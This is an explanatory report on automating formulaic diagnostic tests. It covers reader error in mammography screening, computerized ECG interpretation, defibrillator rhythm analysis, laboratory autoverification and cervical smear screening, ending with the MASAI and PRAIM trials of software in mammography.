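# Automating formulaic diagnostic tests: where it reduces error and how it fails

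## Formulaic tests and how reading errors are measured

A formulaic test is a medical test that uses a standard input to answer one fixed question, with a small set of possible answers. In screening mammography, a radiographer X-rays the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms, and the question is whether she should come back for further tests. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and whoever interprets it checks the tracing against a known list of abnormal patterns. A blood analyser might measure the potassium in a sample and compare the value with a normal range. Hospitals and laboratories run very many of these tests, and software now interprets some of them, alongside a human in some places and alone in others.

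Much of medicine is not formulaic. A doctor who sees a patient with months of tiredness and weight loss has to decide which questions to ask, and has no fixed list of possible answers. Brady (2016) warns in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that even in radiology, interpreting an image is usually not a choice between normal and abnormal, because the patient's history, earlier images and present circumstances all bear on it. This warning applies less to screening, where the reader (the person or software that interprets a test) must choose between recall and no recall. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol of an English trial, reports that readers go through batches of 30 to 50 women, typically without a break, at about two women a minute. The images can be hard to interpret and the work takes skill. It is formulaic only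 in that the question and the possible answers never change.

### Ten thousand women

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and that 80 of them have breast cancer. That is close to real life: NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) gives 19,291 cancers found among 2.15 million women in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. One reader examines all 10,000. The reader's sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, is 90%. The specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears, is 95%. Then:

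- cancers found: 90% of 80 = 72
- cancers missed: 80 − 72 = 8
- false alarms: 5% of the 9,920 women without cancer = 496
- women recalled: 72 + 496 = 568

The recall rate, the share of screened women whom the service calls back, is therefore 5.7%, and the cancer detection rate is 7.2 per 1,000 women screened. The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer, is 72 out of 568, or about 12.7%, so roughly seven of every eight recalled women do not have cancer.

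That looks poor for a reader who is right at least nine times in ten about either group. But there are 124 healthy women for each woman with cancer, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces far more false positives than true positives. If 800 of the 10,000 had cancer, the same reader would have a positive predictive value of 61%. Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here, because cancer is so rare that a reader who cleared everyone without looking would be right 99.2% of the time.

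Real screening programmes have similar accuracy but a different balance between missed cancers and false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that a Dutch service recalled 3.6% of 99,013 women and found 704 cancers, with a positive predictive value of 19.8% and a sensitivity of 81%.

All of this assumes that someone knows which 80 women have cancer, but nobody does on the day of the screen. The reference standard is the evidence used as the truth when scoring a reading. For a recalled woman, it can be a biopsy. For a woman the reader cleared, it has to come from what happens to her later. Some of the eight missed cancers will appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. British services invite women every three years but count interval cancers up to 40 months after the screen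 because invitations often go out late, according to *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*. Other missed cancers will go unnoticed until the next screen. Some interval cancers, however, grew after the screen, so the reader could not have found them.

The choice of reference standard can affect measured sensitivity more than the choice of reader does, so a sensitivity figure means little unless the standard is reported with it. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed the records of 401,682 women in the English programme. Screening found 3,539 cancers, another 813 were interval cancers, and 2,504 more were found at the next screen. For the same readings, sensitivity is 81% if only the screen-detected and interval cancers are counted, and 52% if the cancers from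 the next screen are included. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used the wider standard for 115,973 British women and put the first human reader's sensitivity at 43.7%.

### Moving the threshold

An image rarely shows clearly whether a patient has cancer, so the reader must decide how suspicious it has to look before flagging it. Software has an explicit threshold for this, whereas a human reader's can't be looked up. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested a commercial program that scores each examination from 0 to 100, using a threshold of 40 that an earlier study had chosen to match the average radiologist's specificity.

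Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. The middle row below shows the reader from the example. The other two rows use made-up but plausible values for the same reader with a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
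| High | 80% | 97.5% | 64 | 16 | 248 | 20.5% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 72 | 8 | 496 | 12.7% |
| Low | 95% | 90% | 76 | 4 | 992 | 7.1% |

Going from high to middle adds 31 false alarms for each extra cancer found, and going from middle to low adds 124. The reader is equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue in all three rows.

Screening records show the same trade-off. *Association between Screening Mammography Recall Rate and Interval Cancers* (Burnside, Duffy and colleagues, 2018) compared 84 British screening units over 5.1 million screens. Recall rates ranged from 1.64% to 8.42%, and about 80 to 84 additional recalls were associated with one fewer interval cancer. Because the comparison was between units and years, other differences between the units may partly explain this association. The benefit also seems to diminish as recall rates rise. *An analysis of screen-detected invasive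 cancers by grade* cites modelling in which English services find very few extra cancers once they recall more than 7% of women at first screens and 4% at later ones. Those extra cancers are mainly early, less aggressive changes confined to the milk ducts.

*Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography* reports that recall in the Dutch programme rose from a low rate of 1.2% in 1997–2006 to 2.8% in 2007–2016. The cancer detection rate rose from 5.0 to 6.6 per 1,000, while the positive predictive value fell from 41.2% to 23.2%. Digital images replaced film around the middle of that period, so the looser recall threshold cannot explain all of the rise in detection.

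Statistics alone cannot settle how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found. Screening programmes have mostly set a maximum recall rate but no minimum. Britain aims to recall fewer than 7% of women at a first screen and fewer than 5% at later ones. RSNA's *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers* (2018) points out that there is no agreed minimum.

### How human readers go wrong

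Radiologists commonly divide their errors into overlooked findings, where the reader did not see a visible abnormality, and misjudged findings, where the reader saw it but drew the wrong conclusion. Brady attributes 60–80% of errors to overlooking and 20–40% to misjudging, and reports errors in 3–5% of everyday reports. His figures cover radiology as a whole, and whether an abnormality is judged visible can depend on knowing the outcome. In one study from his review, radiologists examined the earlier mammograms of women who had since developed cancer. They saw signs of it in 41% when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did.

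Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 American radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed at about 1% of what the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the women had cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

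This is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often than common ones. The comparison was between a working clinic and a laboratory session in which the radiologists knew they were in a study, so prevalence was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a comparison without this problem is impossible, since clinicians would notice if half the cases on their list were cancers. Laboratory experiments with ordinary volunteers provide some of the missing evidence. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 16% to 30% as the share of trials containing the target fell from 50% to 10% to 1%. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect even in novices, possibly because the task was easy. On balance, the evidence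 favours a real effect, but its size in the clinic remains uncertain.

The most likely mechanism is that readers who almost never see a cancer require more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had radiologists re-read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, sensitivity was 81%, compared with 61% for the original readers, and specificity was 67%, compared with 98%. The new readers were different people and had no earlier images to compare, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any comparison of software and humans on a test set with a high proportion of cancers, because the humans are probably not reading as they do at work.

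In mammography, there is little evidence that reader fatigue is a reason to automate. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 readers through the mammograms of more than a million women. Sensitivity did not change as readers examined 200 consecutive women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% over the same stretch, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. They also discuss a Norwegian study of 610,104 women that found a small loss: true detections fell by 0.2 per 1,000 over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000. Both patterns could occur if readers raise their threshold as a session goes on. The English readers chose their own pace and breaks, so the result may not apply where somebody else sets the pace.

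Variation between readers is much better established. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, measured eight experienced Dutch radiologists in normal practice and found sensitivities from 51.5% to 75.0%. Years of experience did not explain the spread. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 images. Their sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97% and their specificity from 34% to 85%, although the images were a test set, which distorts the results.

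Agreement between two readers is hard to summarise. Quinn and colleagues found that independent readers disagreed about 6.4% of women at first screens and 2.8% at later ones. These rates are low largely because nearly all the women are healthy and easy to clear. Of the women whom at least one reader flagged at a first screen, both readers flagged only 48%. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance, does not solve this problem, because it falls artificially when one answer is very rare. It was about 62 on a scale to 100 for both first and later screens, and Quinn and colleagues consider it unsuitable for screening.

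### Double reading, and where software fits

Of the 6,856 women in that English data who had cancer at the screen or by the next one, one reader flagged 680 whom the other cleared. Double reading is meant to catch such cases. Two readers judge each examination separately, and a further human review, called arbitration, settles their disagreements. The NHS guidance *Breast screening* requires double reading, whereas American practice mostly relies on one reader.

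The second reader may or may not see the first reader's verdict. *Arbitration guidance*, an NHS document from 2016, describes some services where a third reader decides alone and others that convene a small panel. Some services send only disagreements to arbitration, while others also review cases that both readers want to recall.

In the Dutch study by Duijm and colleagues, a second radiologist raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6% and recall only from 1.24% to 1.36%. Arbitration keeps recall down. At first screens in the English data, at least one reader flagged 12.4% of women, but only 7.5% were recalled after arbitration. The review can also overturn a correct reading. One Dutch woman's cancer surfaced between screens after the first reader had flagged it and the discussion had cleared her. Double reading is also labour-intensive, requiring about 4.3 million readings, before any arbitration,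 for the women screened in England in 2024/25.

Software can take four roles in this arrangement. As an aid, it shows a human reader a score or marks on the image, and the human decides. The reader is then prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result, or the lack of one, over contrary evidence. As an independent second reader, software replaces one of the two humans, and disagreements still go to arbitration.

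In triage, software sorts cases by risk to decide how much human reading each one gets, for instance one reader for low-risk women and two for the rest. Sorting also changes how common cancer is in each group. If the low-prevalence effect is real, this will unintentionally shift the human readers' thresholds.

Kelly and colleagues and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues both list those three roles. Autonomous reading goes further. The software's result is final for some or all cases, so no human reader can catch a silent failure, which is a fault that produces plausible but wrong results and raises no alarm. Triage is close to this, and becomes autonomous reading when a service stops giving its lowest-risk women any human reader.

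## Deciding whether a test suits automation

Before a service picks one of these roles, it has to decide whether the test suits software. Accuracy alone does not settle this, because an error rate that does little harm in one test can be dangerous in another. Six properties of the test and its surroundings are worth checking first.

1. The input is standard. Cases reach the software in the same form, and the software can recognise one that does not fit.
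2. The software has one bounded question to answer. "Does this person need a shock?" is bounded, and "What is wrong with this heart?" is not.
3. Specialists agree on a reference standard. Otherwise nobody can say whether the software is right.
4. Errors come to light quickly. Software repeats its mistakes on every similar case, so a fault that takes two years to surface may affect thousands of people.
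5. The service knows, at least roughly, what a miss and a false alarm each cost. The choice of threshold depends on it.
6. There is a safe fallback for inputs that the software cannot process. This can be a person who takes over the case, or a default action that does little harm in the meantime.

Four routine tests have long records of automation, and each of them falls short on at least one of these properties.

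### Electrocardiograms

A standard electrocardiogram shows about ten seconds of the heart's activity through 12 channels, called leads. The software first finds the tall spikes that appear when the heart's main pumping chambers contract, which are the easiest waves to detect, and measures the gaps between them. Then it looks for the P wave, a small bump before each spike that comes from the upper chambers. Regular spikes with a P wave before each one indicate sinus rhythm, the normal rhythm. The program uses these measurements to select diagnostic statements and prints them on the tracing. Many of the errors start with detecting P waves, which are small and easily lost in noise.

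The accuracy of computerized ECG interpretation depends heavily on the heart rhythm. *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm* (Shah and Rubin, 2007) compared a program with two expert readers on 2,112 tracings. The program was right on 95.0% of tracings with sinus rhythm and 53.5% of tracings with any other rhythm. Its overall accuracy of 88.0% mostly reflects how common sinus rhythm is.

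In *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs*, De Bie, Martignani and colleagues (2020) replayed the same recordings into seven manufacturers' machines. They used 2,123 recordings to test rhythm interpretation and 1,954 to test detection of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle. The ranges below run from the best program to the worst.

| What the program had to recognise | False alarms, among tracings without it | Misses, among tracings with it |
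|---|---|---|
| Any rhythm other than sinus | 2.1–5.5% | 7.5–12.0% |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 0.7–4.4% | 2.7–9.9% |
| Other abnormal rhythms | 1.5–3.0% | 30.5–55.9% |
| Possible acute coronary syndrome | 0.1–1.6% | over 50% |

The lead author worked for one of the manufacturers. The study also left out patients with pacemakers, which makes the programs look more accurate than they are. *Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm* reports that 13.2% of 4,297 computer rhythm statements needed revision, but 7.8% without the pacemaker tracings. By subtraction, about three quarters of the 343 pacemaker tracings had a statement that needed revision.

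The last row of the table has a different weakness. Its reference standard was the majority opinion of three cardiologists, some of whom flagged up to twice as many tracings as others. Some of the "misses" may therefore be cases on which competent doctors would disagree.

The most studied false alarm is a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers quiver, the P waves disappear and the spikes come at irregular intervals. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which reduce clotting but can cause bleeding. Atrial flutter is a related rhythm with the same treatment. Only 8.6% of De Bie and colleagues' tracings showed either rhythm. If two programs both found 95% of those cases, the positive predictive value would be about 93% for a program with a false-positive rate of 0.7%, and about 67% for one with a rate of 4.4%.

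Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) studied such false alarms at 31 Swedish primary care centres in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*. In six months the software reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in 988 patients, and specialists who re-read the tracings found 89 of these reports wrong. The error rate was 7% for fibrillation and 34% for flutter. Extra heartbeats, which make the rhythm irregular, explained about half the mistakes. In one tracing, the movement of a patient's left leg produced waves that the program labelled as flutter.

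The doctor's interpretation was on file for 77 of the 89, and in 36 of those the doctor had accepted the wrong label. Twelve patients started anticoagulants without good reason. None had a major bleed, and five later received a correct diagnosis. All nine queries that doctors sent to a cardiologist ended in a correct diagnosis, so human review worked when doctors used it. The study included only positive reports, so it can't show how much fibrillation the software missed. *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* covers both false positives and missed cases. Among 1,057 tracings with real or reported fibrillation, the software wrongly reported fibrillation in 98, and the figures imply that it labelled 119 true cases as something else.

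The newest programs address the weakest result in the table. Doctors have traditionally looked for a heart attack caused by a blocked artery by checking whether one segment of the tracing, the ST segment, is raised by a set amount. Recent neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, are designed to detect the blocked artery itself. Researchers can check the result with an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, which is a better reference standard than cardiologists' opinions. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (2026) describes an international evaluation in which a network found about 81% of blocked arteries, with a specificity above 90%, while the ST criteria found about 33%.

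Most of this evidence comes from running the software on old tracings. The software's value in practice depends on what a hospital would let it do. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2025) covers 304 patients for whom one hospital had called out its emergency artery team. The alarm was false for 118 of them, and the network correctly identified 86 of those false alarms. It failed to flag about 20 of the 186 patients who did need the team. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2026) covers 2,523 such patients from several American hospitals. The network flagged 93.8% of the 2,076 patients with a heart attack and a responsible artery, and cleared 79.7% of the 133 with no heart attack.

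Even with those high percentages, letting the software cancel alarms would have spared about 106 people an unnecessary procedure but stood down the team for about 129 who had a responsible artery. Wrong cancellations would have outnumbered correct ones because nearly everyone in this group has the disease, unlike in screening. Some of the 129 were less urgent, since sensitivity was 96.3% when the artery was fully or almost fully blocked and 86.9% when blood still flowed normally. Even so, it is safer to use this network to prompt a second look than to cancel an alarm. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* (2026) leaves open whether finding more blocked arteries improves patients' outcomes.

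Software has largely ended mistakes in counting the heart rate, a task De Bie and colleagues consider it reliable at. Doctors and programs both still miss unusual rhythms and heart attacks. Automation has also introduced printed misdiagnoses, which experiments confirm can sway the doctors who read them, and which tend to stay in patients' records.

### Automated defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator is a portable device for bystanders to use on someone whose heart has stopped pumping. The rescuer sticks two pads on the chest, and the device records the heart's rhythm between them. Without an expert reading the tracing, its software checks for ventricular fibrillation, in which the main pumping chambers only quiver, and ventricular tachycardia, in which they beat dangerously fast. A shock can stop either rhythm, so the device advises one if it finds either. Otherwise the rescuer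 carries on with chest compressions.

Chest compressions distort the ECG signal, so the rescuer usually has to pause them while the rhythm is analyzed. *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* explains that guidelines call for a check every two minutes and that each interruption reduces the chance of survival.

The American Heart Association published performance goals for the rhythm-detection software in automated external defibrillators in 1997. HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities AEDs* notes that the 2005 treatment guidelines left them unchanged. The goals differ by rhythm and assume a signal free of interference. Developers can test a device on stored recordings before anyone relies on it. *Efficacy of an automated external defibrillator* (1986) describes an early test on 205 rhythms recorded during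 cardiac arrests.

Field use was harder. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) reviewed 3,448 rhythms that devices in Boston had stored over three years. Specificity was 99.9%, but only 81.0% of shockable rhythms received a shock. Of the 132 errors, two were unnecessary shocks and 130 were missed shocks. The reviewers attributed 55 of the missed shocks to the device and 70 to the operator, and could not classify five. Without the operator errors, sensitivity would have been about 91 or 92%. A laboratory test of the software alone would not have revealed those errors, which accounted for more than half of the missed shocks.

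Newer devices start the analysis while compressions continue. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (2024) reports an overall sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3% in real arrests, both within the goals. During compressions, however, the software fell short on flat-line rhythms, where the heart's own signal is weakest, correctly withholding a shock in only 86.5% of them. In the same study, the software recommended a shock 78 times for very faint ventricular fibrillation, a rate of 75%. No goal covers that rhythm, so nobody can score those decisions as right or wrong. Goals for children are also missing, so researchers have had to judge the devices against adult goals, according to *Automated external defibrillator*.

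A threshold can also be too low. Hulleman, Blom and colleagues (2018), in *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator*, describe a 47-year-old man whose lower heart chambers had stopped beating while the upper chambers still quivered. The defibrillator shocked him because it misclassified the small waves from the upper chambers as ventricular fibrillation. It accepted waves as small as 0.08 millivolts, a lower limit than other devices used.

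These devices read the rhythm themselves, so the rescuer can't misread it. Handling mistakes remained and were the largest group of errors in Boston. The devices also introduce a new harm, a pause in compressions, which people accept because waiting for someone who can read a tracing is worse. A missed shock is serious too, but the rescuer resumes compressions and the device checks the rhythm again two minutes later.

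### Laboratory results

Autoverification automates a different kind of judgement: whether a measured result is believable. Traditionally, laboratory staff looked over an analyser's blood results before the doctor received them. With autoverification, a set of rules checks them instead. Results that pass every rule go to the doctor without staff seeing them, and the rest are held for a person to review.

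*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (2026) describes four checks. The system holds patients' results if the laboratory's regular measurements of control samples become unstable and staff cannot correct the problem. It also holds any result for which the analyser reports a fault, such as a clot, a bubble or too little blood. It then compares the value with a permitted range, which the laboratory set from six years of its own results and reviewed with hormone specialists. Finally, it compares the value with the same patient's previous value, which is known as a delta check.

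The delta check has to allow for normal variation, and the exact rule affects how many results it holds. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* describes two versions for HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels over recent weeks. One holds a result that differs from the patient's last by more than 8.5%, and the other holds any difference above 0.5 units. If a patient goes from 8.0 to 8.6, a rise of 7.5%, the first rule releases the result and the second holds it. In the laboratory's data, the first rule passed 98.8% of results at this step and the second passed 95.4%. The two rules gave different outcomes for 1,618 patients.

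An analyser that draws up too little of the sample, or a drug that interferes with the chemistry, can produce a wrong number that looks ordinary. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* added nine consistency checks for such cases, which compare results that should move together, such as creatinine and urea, two waste products that the kidneys remove. In the system that *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (2026) describes, all the rules run at once, and the specialist who receives a held result sees which rule stopped it.

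Laboratories release about four fifths of results automatically. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports a rate of 78.86% for 83,699 blood-clotting samples. Each of the four clotting tests passed more than 90% of the time, but the whole sample was held if any one of them failed. The HbA1c laboratory released between 78.8% and 83.7% of 47,887 samples, depending on the version of the rules. In the most permissive version, logical rules stopped 14.15% of results, the delta check 1.09%, the reporting limits 0.87% and the analyser's own warnings 0.33%.

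All of these figures measure saved labour. Errors caught are harder to count, and errors missed are harder still. Experienced staff in the HbA1c laboratory reviewed the held samples and judged that the rules had stopped them correctly, but reviewing them cannot detect a wrong result that was released. If someone swaps the tubes of two healthy patients, both results may pass every check, and a patient with no earlier result has no delta check. To learn its miss rate, a laboratory has to verify a random sample of released results some other way, for instance by repeating the measurement on a second analyser, though even that would not detect swapped tubes.

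With the rules in place, a tired or hurried person can no longer approve a result that a colleague would have stopped. The rules do not prevent mistakes made before the tube reaches the analyser. They also create a new danger, because a badly chosen limit applies to every sample.

### Cervical smears

Cervical screening looks for abnormal cells that could turn into cancer. For most of its history, a trained screener searched the whole slide under a microscope. Conventional smears were messy, and laboratories changed how they prepared slides before they automated the reading. In liquid-based cytology, the sample goes into a preserving fluid and a machine spreads a cleaner layer of cells on the slide. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening* (2024) says that manufacturers developed the method primarily for automated screening. The method also cut unusable samples from 7–8% to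 about 1% in an English pilot, according to Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) in *MAVARIC*, the main British trial of automated reading.

The trial tested two machines. The ThinPrep imager scans a slide, picks the 22 areas most likely to hold abnormal cells and moves the microscope to each. The FocalPoint system shows ten areas, ranks the slides by risk and marks up to a quarter of them as needing no further review. With either machine, a screener who sees anything suspicious examines the whole slide.

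The trial included 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. For 48,271 of them, staff read the same slide both by hand and with a machine's help, and the worse result determined the woman's follow-up. The reference standard was a biopsy showing cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat. Assisted reading found 92% as many of these cases as manual reading. Manual reading found 83 cases that assisted reading missed, and assisted reading found 31 that manual reading missed. Women whom both methods cleared had no biopsy, so the trial could compare the two methods but couldn't measure the true sensitivity of either.

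A review of the missed cases found that in about a quarter, the machine had not shown the abnormal cells to the screener. In most of the others, the machine displayed the cells but the screener did not recognise them. Some cells lay at the edge of an area, where manual screeners would have seen them twice because they overlap their fields of view. Staff also found the assisted work more monotonous, which Kitchener and colleagues suggest may have lowered vigilance. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because the disagreements were spread evenly over three years.

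Screeners read 19 or 20 slides an hour with a machine and eight or nine without one, but Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing assisted reading because it was less sensitive.

The part of the system with the least human involvement did better. FocalPoint marked 22% of slides as needing no further review, and those slides held 3.1% of the serious cases. That share was below 1% among routine screening samples. So a machine that sets aside the plainly normal slides may suit this test better than one that shows a person where to look.

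Other studies contradict the main result. Most earlier ones found more abnormalities with automation, but many compared one period with the next, or different slides from the same woman, and often had no biopsies. A Scottish evaluation of about 110,000 samples found similar rates of high-grade abnormality with either method, also judged from cells rather than biopsies. The Manchester study has a stronger design, although it covers only one laboratory and machines that are now old.

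Current digital systems photograph the slide and show a gallery of suspicious cells on a screen. American regulators approved the best-documented of these, Hologic's Genius, in 2024. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (2026) reports a validation on 890 slides in which Genius had a sensitivity of 98.2% to 100% for mildly atypical cells or worse. Reading times were 37 to 77 seconds, compared with three to five minutes for an older microscope system. In that validation, a result counted as concordant when two of three pathologists using the system agreed, which is an easier standard than a biopsy. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* lists a sensitivity between 66.7% and 91.7% for the same product.

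The largest study, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (2020), covers 0.7 million women in China and reports that reading slides with AI was more sensitive to serious changes than reading them by hand. Cytologists, the specialists who read these slides, confirmed more than 99% of the results the software had classed as normal. As with mammograms, agreement is high partly because nearly everyone screened is healthy.

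Automation has reduced the number of abnormal cells that screeners miss because they never look at them, but screeners still misjudge the cells they do see about as often as before. Automation has also introduced a new source of error, because a screener who sees only selected areas cannot notice an abnormal cell outside them.

### Scoring the four tests

Defibrillators and autoverification can act without an expert looking at each case because both answer a narrow question and have a tolerable default, which is to continue compressions or to hold the result. They didn't need near-perfect accuracy for this; the Boston defibrillators failed to deliver almost one in five of the shocks they should have. Electrocardiogram software has to answer dozens of questions at once, and its errors often surface only when somebody re-reads old tracings, so a competent reader needs to check all its output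 except the simplest measurements.

The scores below are judgements and depend partly on the setting. A hospital where cardiologists re-read every electrocardiogram has a much better fallback than a rural clinic where nobody does.

| Property | Electrocardiogram | Defibrillator | Autoverification | Cervical smear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard input | Partly: movement and pacemakers cause errors | Partly: compressions distort the signal | Yes: the analyser flags many faulty samples | Yes, since liquid-based slides |
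| One bounded question | No: many possible diagnoses | Yes: shock or no shock | Yes: release or hold | Yes: clear or refer, by grade |
| Agreed reference standard | Partly: good for common rhythms, and for blocked arteries after an angiogram | Mostly: very faint fibrillation is unsettled | Partly: a plausible wrong result is hard to prove | Partly: biopsy, but only for referred women |
| Fast feedback on errors | No | Partly: stored recordings allow review, if someone does it | Partly: fast for machine faults, poor for single results | No: a missed case may take years to appear |
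| Known cost of each error | Partly: depends on the diagnosis | Yes: a missed shock can be fatal | Partly: depends on the test | Mostly: extra examinations against missed precancer |
| Safe fallback | Only where a skilled reader checks | Yes: compressions, then another analysis | Yes: a specialist reviews the result | Yes: a person screens the whole slide |

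## Choosing the software's role in mammography screening

Screening mammography meets most of the six conditions from the previous section. The images are standard, the question is bounded, and a human can take over any examination the software cannot process. Its weakness is slow feedback, as with cervical smears. It has stronger trial evidence than the other tests in this report, and researchers have tried software in all four roles.

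### The first software aids

American regulators approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. A radiologist read the images as usual, then turned on the software's marks and looked again at the spots it had marked as suspicious before deciding. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon paid extra for the use of the software. By 2008 radiologists used it on about three quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

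Large studies of ordinary practice came after the software had spread, and the results were poor. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 American centres, seven of which introduced the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in cancers found. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 626,000 digital mammograms read with or without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it.

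Neither study was randomised, so the small differences mean little, but a large benefit would probably have shown up. The most likely reason none did is that the software marked far too much. Nearly all the marks were on harmless tissue, and a radiologist who dismisses hundreds of false marks will probably dismiss some true ones too.

Newer programs learn from images whose outcomes are known, and their developers have also made them place fewer marks. The trials below differ more in the software's role than in the software itself.

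### Triage combined with an aid

MASAI, a Swedish study, was the first randomised trial of such software in mammography screening. In the procedure described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of women received each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, because earlier studies of the program had found 87–90% of screen-detected cancers in that top tenth.

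Radiologists also used the software as an aid when reading. They saw the score from the start, read the images, and only then turned on the marks, which were available for scores of 8 and above. They were told to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without software, and the second could see the first one's assessment.

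*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports screening results for 105,915 women. Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the software group and 262 among 52,872 in the comparison group, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000. The software group had 83 more recalls (1,110 against 1,027) and 76 more detected cancers, which is a very good result given that most recalled women normally turn out to be healthy. It also required 61,248 human readings, 44.2% fewer than the comparison group's 109,692.

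The trial's main question, however, was about interval cancers. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, so the software group did not need to have fewer interval cancers. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% by weighing interval cancers against the saving in work, so it is partly a value judgement. The trial passes only if the whole confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, stays below the margin.

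Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the comparison group. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software narrowly met the non-inferiority limit of 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. At the Swedish comparison group's rate, an 18% increase would mean about 32 extra per 100,000 women.

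News coverage went further. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the counts were 82 and 93, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance. The differences by cancer type, such as 38 versus 48 larger interval cancers, could also easily be chance, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as description.

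Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it. Those are strong results for a method that removes nearly half the reading. But MASAI tested several changes together, so we can't tell how much of the extra detection came from the marks, the visible score, or the instruction to recall the top 1%. A service that adopts only the triage would be using a method the trial did not test. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading, most were experienced, and all used one make of mammography machine.

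### An aid that radiologists could choose to use

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme that tested software as an aid within ordinary double reading. The software labels more than half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologist's work list. It also provides a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judges one of these examinations unsuspicious, the software shows an alert with the location of the finding, and the radiologist can accept or reject it.

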